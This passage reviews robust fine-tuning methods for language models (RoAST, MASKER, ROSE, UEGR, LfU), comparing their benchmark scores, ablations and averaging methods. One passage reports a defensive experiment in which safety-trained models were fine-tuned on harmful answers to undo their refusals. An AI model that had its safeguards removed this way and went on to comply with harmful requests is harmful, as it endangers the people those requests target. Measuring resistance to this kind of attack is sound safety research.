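| Vanilla | 56.76 | 58.52 |
| SMART | 55.18 | 50.92 |
| FreeLB | 62.39 | 61.69 |

The order is the same in both columns, which is some evidence that the small set is informative. Kim and colleagues do not report a score for RoAST on the hidden set.

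### How much depends on the averaging

Kim and colleagues anticipated doubts about averaging relative improvements and offered two alternatives. One is the average rank over the five measures. RoAST averages 1.8 on sentiment and 3.6 on entailment, while weight consolidation, the next best, averages 3.6 and 5.2. Ranks keep a single large gain from dominating, but they don't show how large any difference is. For example, RoAST ranks first on sentiment validation accuracy with a lead over SMART of 0.01 points, equivalent to less than a tenth of one sentence in the validation set.

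The other alternative is the ordinary average in points. Kim and colleagues write that by this measure RoAST gains 1.16 points over vanilla fine-tuning and SMART gains 0.79, which makes RoAST's gain 46.72% larger. These figures are for entailment, though the paper's appendix labels them as sentiment. When the average is recalculated for sentiment, RoAST scores 89.35 and LP-FT, its closest rival, scores 89.21, so RoAST's lead shrinks to 0.14 points.

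RoAST's lead on sentiment disappears if the TextFooler set made against RoBERTa is left out. Calculated from the per-dataset scores, its average relative improvement then falls from 18.4% to about 14.1%, slightly below LP-FT's 14.6%, so the two methods are about level. RoAST's lead on entailment holds up better. With both corresponding TextFooler sets left out, its improvement is still about 7.7%, compared with about 5.3% for the next-best method.

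### Other language models

Kim and colleagues also trained five other models of similar size, reusing the settings they had found for RoBERTa-large. They compared RoAST with vanilla fine-tuning, perturbation alone and weight consolidation. RoAST had a higher average relative improvement than the last two techniques in 11 of 12 cases, which covered six models, including RoBERTa-large, on two tasks each.

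The exception is ELECTRA-large on entailment, where perturbation alone improved on vanilla fine-tuning by 7.89%, compared with 4.39% for RoAST. The paper's main comparison measures every model against vanilla BERT-large instead, and there the same ELECTRA scores put RoAST ahead, by 42.96% to 41.36%. The ranking changes because changing the baseline changes how much weight each measure gets.

RoAST raised validation accuracy and adversarial accuracy in all 12 cases, improved anomaly detection in 11 and calibration in 10, but raised accuracy on shifted data in only seven. The adversarial result is probably the best evidence that the adversarial gains aren't just an effect of the texts made against vanilla RoBERTa, since four of the six models were never TextFooler's targets. The size of the gain varies a lot among those four. On sentiment, ALBERT-xxlarge's adversarial accuracy rose from 64.13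 to 78.20, while ELECTRA-large's rose from 74.15 to 74.74, well within the variation between its runs.

Kim and colleagues tested a seventh model, GPT2-large, on sentiment only. The other six process a whole text at once or are trained to use context on both sides of a word, whereas GPT-2 predicts each word from the ones before it. RoAST's average relative improvement was 5.07%. Almost all of it came from anomaly detection, where AUROC rose from 95.30 to 97.16, closing 40% of the gap to a perfect score. Adversarial accuracy rose from 62.38 to 64.96, but accuracy on shifted data fell from 84.33 to 81.91 and calibration error rose from 8.01 to 8.52. Measured in points instead of relative improvement, the average gain over the five measures is about 0.3.

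## Other experiments on robust fine-tuning, by Shin's group and by others

RoAST hardly changed accuracy on HANS, the test for word-overlap shortcuts. Shin's group had already tried a more direct way to discourage shortcuts in *MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020), which studied text classifiers that rely too much on a few keywords. For example, a model that recognizes news about the company Apple by relying only on the word "apple" will confidently misclassify "I ate an apple this morning", and it may miss an article that quotes Tim Cook without naming the company. The first mistake is a failure of anomaly detection and the second is a failure to generalize under distribution shift. Both come from relying on the keyword, so one remedy might help with both.

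### MASKER: training a model to use context

MASKER starts by finding the keywords. Moon and colleagues fine-tune a vanilla model and add up the attention it gives each word across the training set, where attention is the word's weight in the model's representation of a text. The highest-scoring words become the keywords, ten times as many as there are classes. Choosing words that are unusually frequent in one class takes less computation, but on Amazon product reviews it produced uninformative keywords such as "305", while attention produced words such as "watch".

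The classifier's training loss then gets two extra terms:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{MKR}} L_{\text{MKR}} + \lambda_{\text{MER}} L_{\text{MER}}$$

For the reconstruction term, $L_{\text{MKR}}$, MASKER hides each keyword with probability 0.5, and the model predicts the hidden words from the rest of the text. For the entropy term, $L_{\text{MER}}$, it hides each non-keyword with probability 0.9 and penalizes the model for favoring any label. If little remains of a review except "watch", the model shouldn't be confident in any label. Both terms have a weight of 0.001 for anomaly detection, and the entropy weight drops to 0.0001 for transfer to other domains.

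MASKER also replaces the usual output layer with a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, which lets the model reject every class. The vanilla baseline keeps the usual layer, so part of any gain could come from this change.

For anomaly detection, Moon and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on newsgroup posts or Amazon reviews and tested each model against five sources of foreign text. AUROC rose in all 30 combinations, by 0.8 to 14.0 points. They highlight BERT trained on newsgroup posts, whose AUROC rose from 87.0 to 98.6 with SST-2 film reviews as the foreign text. RoBERTa's AUROC rose from 94.7 to 98.2 on the same test.

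To test transfer between domains, Shin's group trained sentiment models on one of three review datasets (IMDB, SST-2 or Fine Food) and tested them on the other two. MASKER raised accuracy in all 18 cases, on average by 4.7 points for BERT, 2.5 for RoBERTa and 5.6 for ALBERT, while accuracy on the dataset used for training changed by about a point at most. The gains were less consistent in scoring how similar two sentences are. For RoBERTa trained on news headlines, MASKER lowered the correlation with human scores on video descriptions from 93.3 to 90.3.

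Tests of the separate parts, all with BERT, show which ones produce the gains. In the detection column, a quarter of the Amazon product classes count as familiar text and the rest as unfamiliar.

| Version | Detection (AUROC) | Fine Food to SST-2 (accuracy) | Fine Food to IMDB (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 78.46 | 67.55 | 77.31 |
| New output layer only | 80.56 | 64.57 | 81.34 |
| Reconstruction, random words | 80.52 | 78.79 | 84.56 |
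| Reconstruction, attention keywords | 83.33 | 75.57 | 79.32 |
| Entropy term, random words | 81.51 | 79.50 | 84.61 |
| Entropy term, attention keywords | 82.60 | 75.80 | 82.13 |
| Full MASKER | 85.48 | 80.02 | 85.57 |

For detection, the choice of keywords clearly matters. For transfer from food reviews, which produced the largest gains, hiding random words worked *better* than hiding keywords when only one term was in use. Keywords did better in seven of the eight such comparisons on the other transfers, so the idea isn't wrong, but the biggest improvements may owe more to hiding words in general. A version with both terms and random words would have settled this, and Moon and colleagues don't report one. (Their text also gives 75.6% as the starting point for Fine Food to SST-2. That figure matches the version with reconstruction alone, and vanilla BERT's score was 67.6%.)

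The study covers two of the four kinds of robustness in RoAST's benchmark. It has no test with adversarial text and none of calibration.

### Two related studies from 2022

RoAST's first author also worked with Shin on data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training texts. In *What Makes Better Augmentation Strategies?*, Kim, Kang and colleagues note that augmentation helps most when labelled examples are scarce or unevenly spread over the classes, and that the best kind of alteration varies by task. They therefore favor learning an augmentation policy for each task. Their goal, stated in the subtitle, is to "Augment Difficult but Not too Different". A larger change to a text may teach the model more, but it is also more likely to alter the meaning. RoAST's designers faced the same tradeoff when they chose to perturb embeddings rather than swap words. The augmentation study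 is mainly about classifying text well from limited data, which is closer to RoAST's validation accuracy than to any of its robustness measures.

*Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022), also from Shin's group, deals with misleading cues in training data. Suppose most positive reviews mention a famous actor. A model may then do badly on the small group of negative reviews that mention the actor, even if its overall accuracy is high. The method assumes that the cue is labeled for only a minority of training examples. It splits the unlabeled examples into parts and predicts the cue in each part with a model trained on the labeled examples and the other parts. It then trains the final classifier with Group DRO, which focuses on whichever group has the highest loss.

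The method is meant to improve worst-group accuracy, which RoAST's benchmark doesn't measure, although HANS comes close. It requires someone to identify the cue in advance. MASKER and RoAST don't require this, which makes them easier to apply but less targeted.

### ROSE: selective updates a year earlier

*ROSE* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used selective training for adversarial robustness a year before RoAST appeared. RoAST doesn't cite *ROSE* or include its method in the benchmark.

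ROSE passes each text through the model twice, each time with dropout, which switches off a random set of its internal units. The two passes give slightly different label probabilities, and ROSE measures the difference with the same two-way Kullback–Leibler divergence that RoAST uses. It computes how strongly each parameter affects this divergence, then updates only the parameters with the smallest effect, using the ordinary task loss. A second version compares each parameter's current gradient with a running average of earlier ones to filter out aggressive updates. An ensemble version averages the two versions' masks, which determine which parameters are updated.

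RoAST selects parameters very differently from ROSE. It favors those with a large influence on the training loss, which is computed partly on disturbed text. A parameter that reacts strongly to disturbance could therefore rank high in RoAST and be updated often, while ROSE would freeze it.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on four tasks, with five random seeds each, and tested the models on ordinary validation data and AdvGLUE. They avoided automatic attacks because these often produce invalid or ambiguous text. The averages below come from their scores for the individual tasks.

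| Method, with RoBERTa-large | Ordinary accuracy | AdvGLUE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 92.2 | 55.4 |
| Child-Tuning | 92.0 | 53.7 |
| FreeLB | 92.7 | 59.2 |
| SMART | 92.2 | 60.0 |
| ROSE, ensemble version | 91.9 | 64.3 |

More than half of ROSE's gain came from one task, recognizing duplicate questions, where accuracy rose from 40.60 to 60.51. On SST-2, it rose from 56.08 to 60.81. The ensemble's performance depends heavily on how it weights the two masks. With equal weights, the average of ordinary and adversarial accuracy was 78.10. With a weight of 0.9 for the dropout-based mask, it fell to 73.22, below the vanilla score of 73.81, which is odd because the dropout-based mask alone scored 77.27.

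The Child-Tuning result also matters for RoAST, because the two methods select parameters by nearly the same importance score. Here Child-Tuning did worse than vanilla fine-tuning on adversarial text, but it did better in the SST-2 experiments by Kim and colleagues. This suggests that updating the most important parameters doesn't reliably make a model robust. It isn't a test of RoAST, though, because RoAST chooses its parameters again every epoch, while Child-Tuning keeps the same ones throughout training.

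Jiang and colleagues also tested whether ROSE makes models less reliant on shortcuts. They trained models on examples where a grammatical feature and a superficial one, such as length, both predicted the label, then tested them on examples where only the grammatical feature did. Models trained with ROSE relied more on grammar than models fine-tuned the standard way. Jiang and colleagues did not measure calibration or anomaly detection.

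### Changing words or changing embeddings

Researchers outside Shin's group have also tested RoAST's other component, embedding perturbation. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) compared it with methods that alter the text itself in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*. Altering the input text, or adding altered texts to the data before training, gave better robustness, while perturbing the embeddings significantly improved generalization.

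RoAST's own component tests weakly support the same conclusion. Without selective training, word swaps gave very slightly better adversarial accuracy than embedding perturbation, but lower validation accuracy.

A possible reason is that an embedding perturbation usually doesn't correspond to any real word. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training. Word-swapping attacks differ from the perturbations RoAST uses in training.

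### UEGR: a very similar method in 2025

*Unified Enhancement of the Generalization and Robustness of Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also combines embedding perturbation with selective updates. Its method, UEGR, passes each disturbed text through the model twice with dropout. The loss is the sum of the task loss on the original text, the average task loss on the disturbed text and a penalty for disagreement between the two passes. RoAST instead penalizes disagreement between the model's predictions for the original and disturbed texts.

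UEGR's selection step is almost the same as RoAST's. It uses the same squared-gradient scores, logistic formula, random mask, scaling, and ranges for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Sun and colleagues also print the formula with the same apparent sign error. One difference is that UEGR divides each score by the range of all scores, while RoAST uses ranks. If a few scores are very large, nearly all the others are close to zero after this division and get almost the same probability.

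Sun and colleagues report that UEGR modestly improves ordinary accuracy. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, it raised the average score from 79.02 to 80.76 for BERT-base and from 81.79 to 83.21 for RoBERTa-base. R-AT, an earlier method that combines adversarial training with dropout, reached 80.05 and 82.53.

Sun and colleagues also added selective updates to R-AT in three older, smaller types of network. This raised average accuracy on four English and Chinese datasets by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Developers commonly train such networks from scratch. If Sun and colleagues did too, the networks had no general knowledge from pre-training to protect, so selective updates may work partly by limiting overfitting, as many other techniques do.

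They measure robustness as the average relative improvement over vanilla BERT-large, for the same six models and two tasks as RoAST. All 12 UEGR scores are within 1.25 points of RoAST's, and 11 are slightly lower. For example, DeBERTa-large on sentiment scores 51.35 with UEGR and 52.23 with RoAST. The vanilla scores are also within 1.8 points of those Kim and colleagues published.

Sun and colleagues don't cite RoAST in the UEGR paper or test it as a baseline. They also don't list the shifted or adversarial datasets they used for their robustness scores. So the close match can't count as a replication of RoAST, and its cause is unclear.

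### Learning from the Undesirable: disturbing the model itself

Kim's later work moved to larger models that generate text. *Learning from the Undesirable* (Nam, Kim and Jeong, 2025) addresses how fine-tuning on a small dataset can damage abilities the model already had, a problem that also motivated RoAST. Shin is not an author, though the paper cites earlier work by Jeong and Shin on training models to give consistent outputs. It does not cite RoAST or compare against it.

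The method, LfU, disturbs the model instead of the text. At each training step it attaches small adjustable components $\theta_{\text{aux}}$ to every layer and moves them one step in the direction that makes the loss *larger*:

$$\theta_{\text{aux}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{aux}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{g_{\text{aux}}}{\lVert g_{\text{aux}} \rVert_2}$$

Here $g_{\text{aux}}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those components, and $\alpha$ is a step size, not RoAST's masking ratio. The update produces a slightly worse version of the model. LfU then adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for differences between the two versions' internal representations, so training favors a model that a harmful update would change less.

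Nam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average on three mathematics tests from 37.9 to 51.5, and LfU raised it to 54.2. Ordinary fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset lowered the mathematics score to 37.0, while LfU on the same dataset raised it to 43.2. The paper's headline gain of 16.8% is the 6.2-point difference between these last two scores, divided by 37.0.

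The largest effects were on robustness to further training. Nam and colleagues first trained models to refuse harmful requests, then gave each one five training steps on harmful answers. The share of harmful requests in the HEx-PHI set that succeeded rose from 2.7% to 34.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, but only from 2.4% to 5.8% with LfU. An attacker could easily continue beyond five steps, so this shows only that LfU slows the damage. LfU also cut the standard deviation of accuracy across five rewordings of the GSM8k prompt by 92.1%.

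The method behind these gains takes about three times as long per training step as ordinary fine-tuning, or 1.7 times as long in a lighter version. The gains also depend on the settings. Reducing the penalty's weight from 5 to 1 lowered the mathematics score to 48.1, below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Independent tests and the problem of pooling scores

Title searches found no independent re-test of RoAST, although one could exist in a paper on another subject. The studies above test related ideas, and combining their scores to rank the methods would be a mistake.

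| Study | Models | Kinds of robustness measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (RoAST) | Mainly RoBERTa-large | Distribution shift, adversarial text, calibration, anomaly detection |
| Moon and colleagues (MASKER) | BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | Distribution shift, anomaly detection |
| Jiang and colleagues (ROSE) | RoBERTa-base and -large | Adversarial text, reliance on superficial features |
| Sun and colleagues (UEGR) | Six large models for robustness | A combined score, without separate measures |
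| Nam and colleagues (LfU) | Mainly Llama-3.1-8B | Reworded prompts, harmful further training, noisy inputs |

The papers also calculate percentage gains differently. MASKER raised AUROC by 11.6 points, from 87.0 to 98.6. Moon and colleagues call this a 13.3% gain because they divide by the starting score. RoAST's formula divides by the gap between the starting score and 100, which would make it 89%.

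Scores can differ even when the model and test set are the same. RoAST and ROSE both report results for RoBERTa-large trained on SST-2 with SMART and tested on AdvGLUE's public sentiment texts. SMART scored 55.18 in RoAST, below vanilla fine-tuning at 56.76, but 59.12 in ROSE, above vanilla fine-tuning at 56.08. The two groups used different training settings and random seeds. The gap between the SMART scores is only about six of the 148 test sentences, but it is enough to reverse the conclusion about whether SMART helps.
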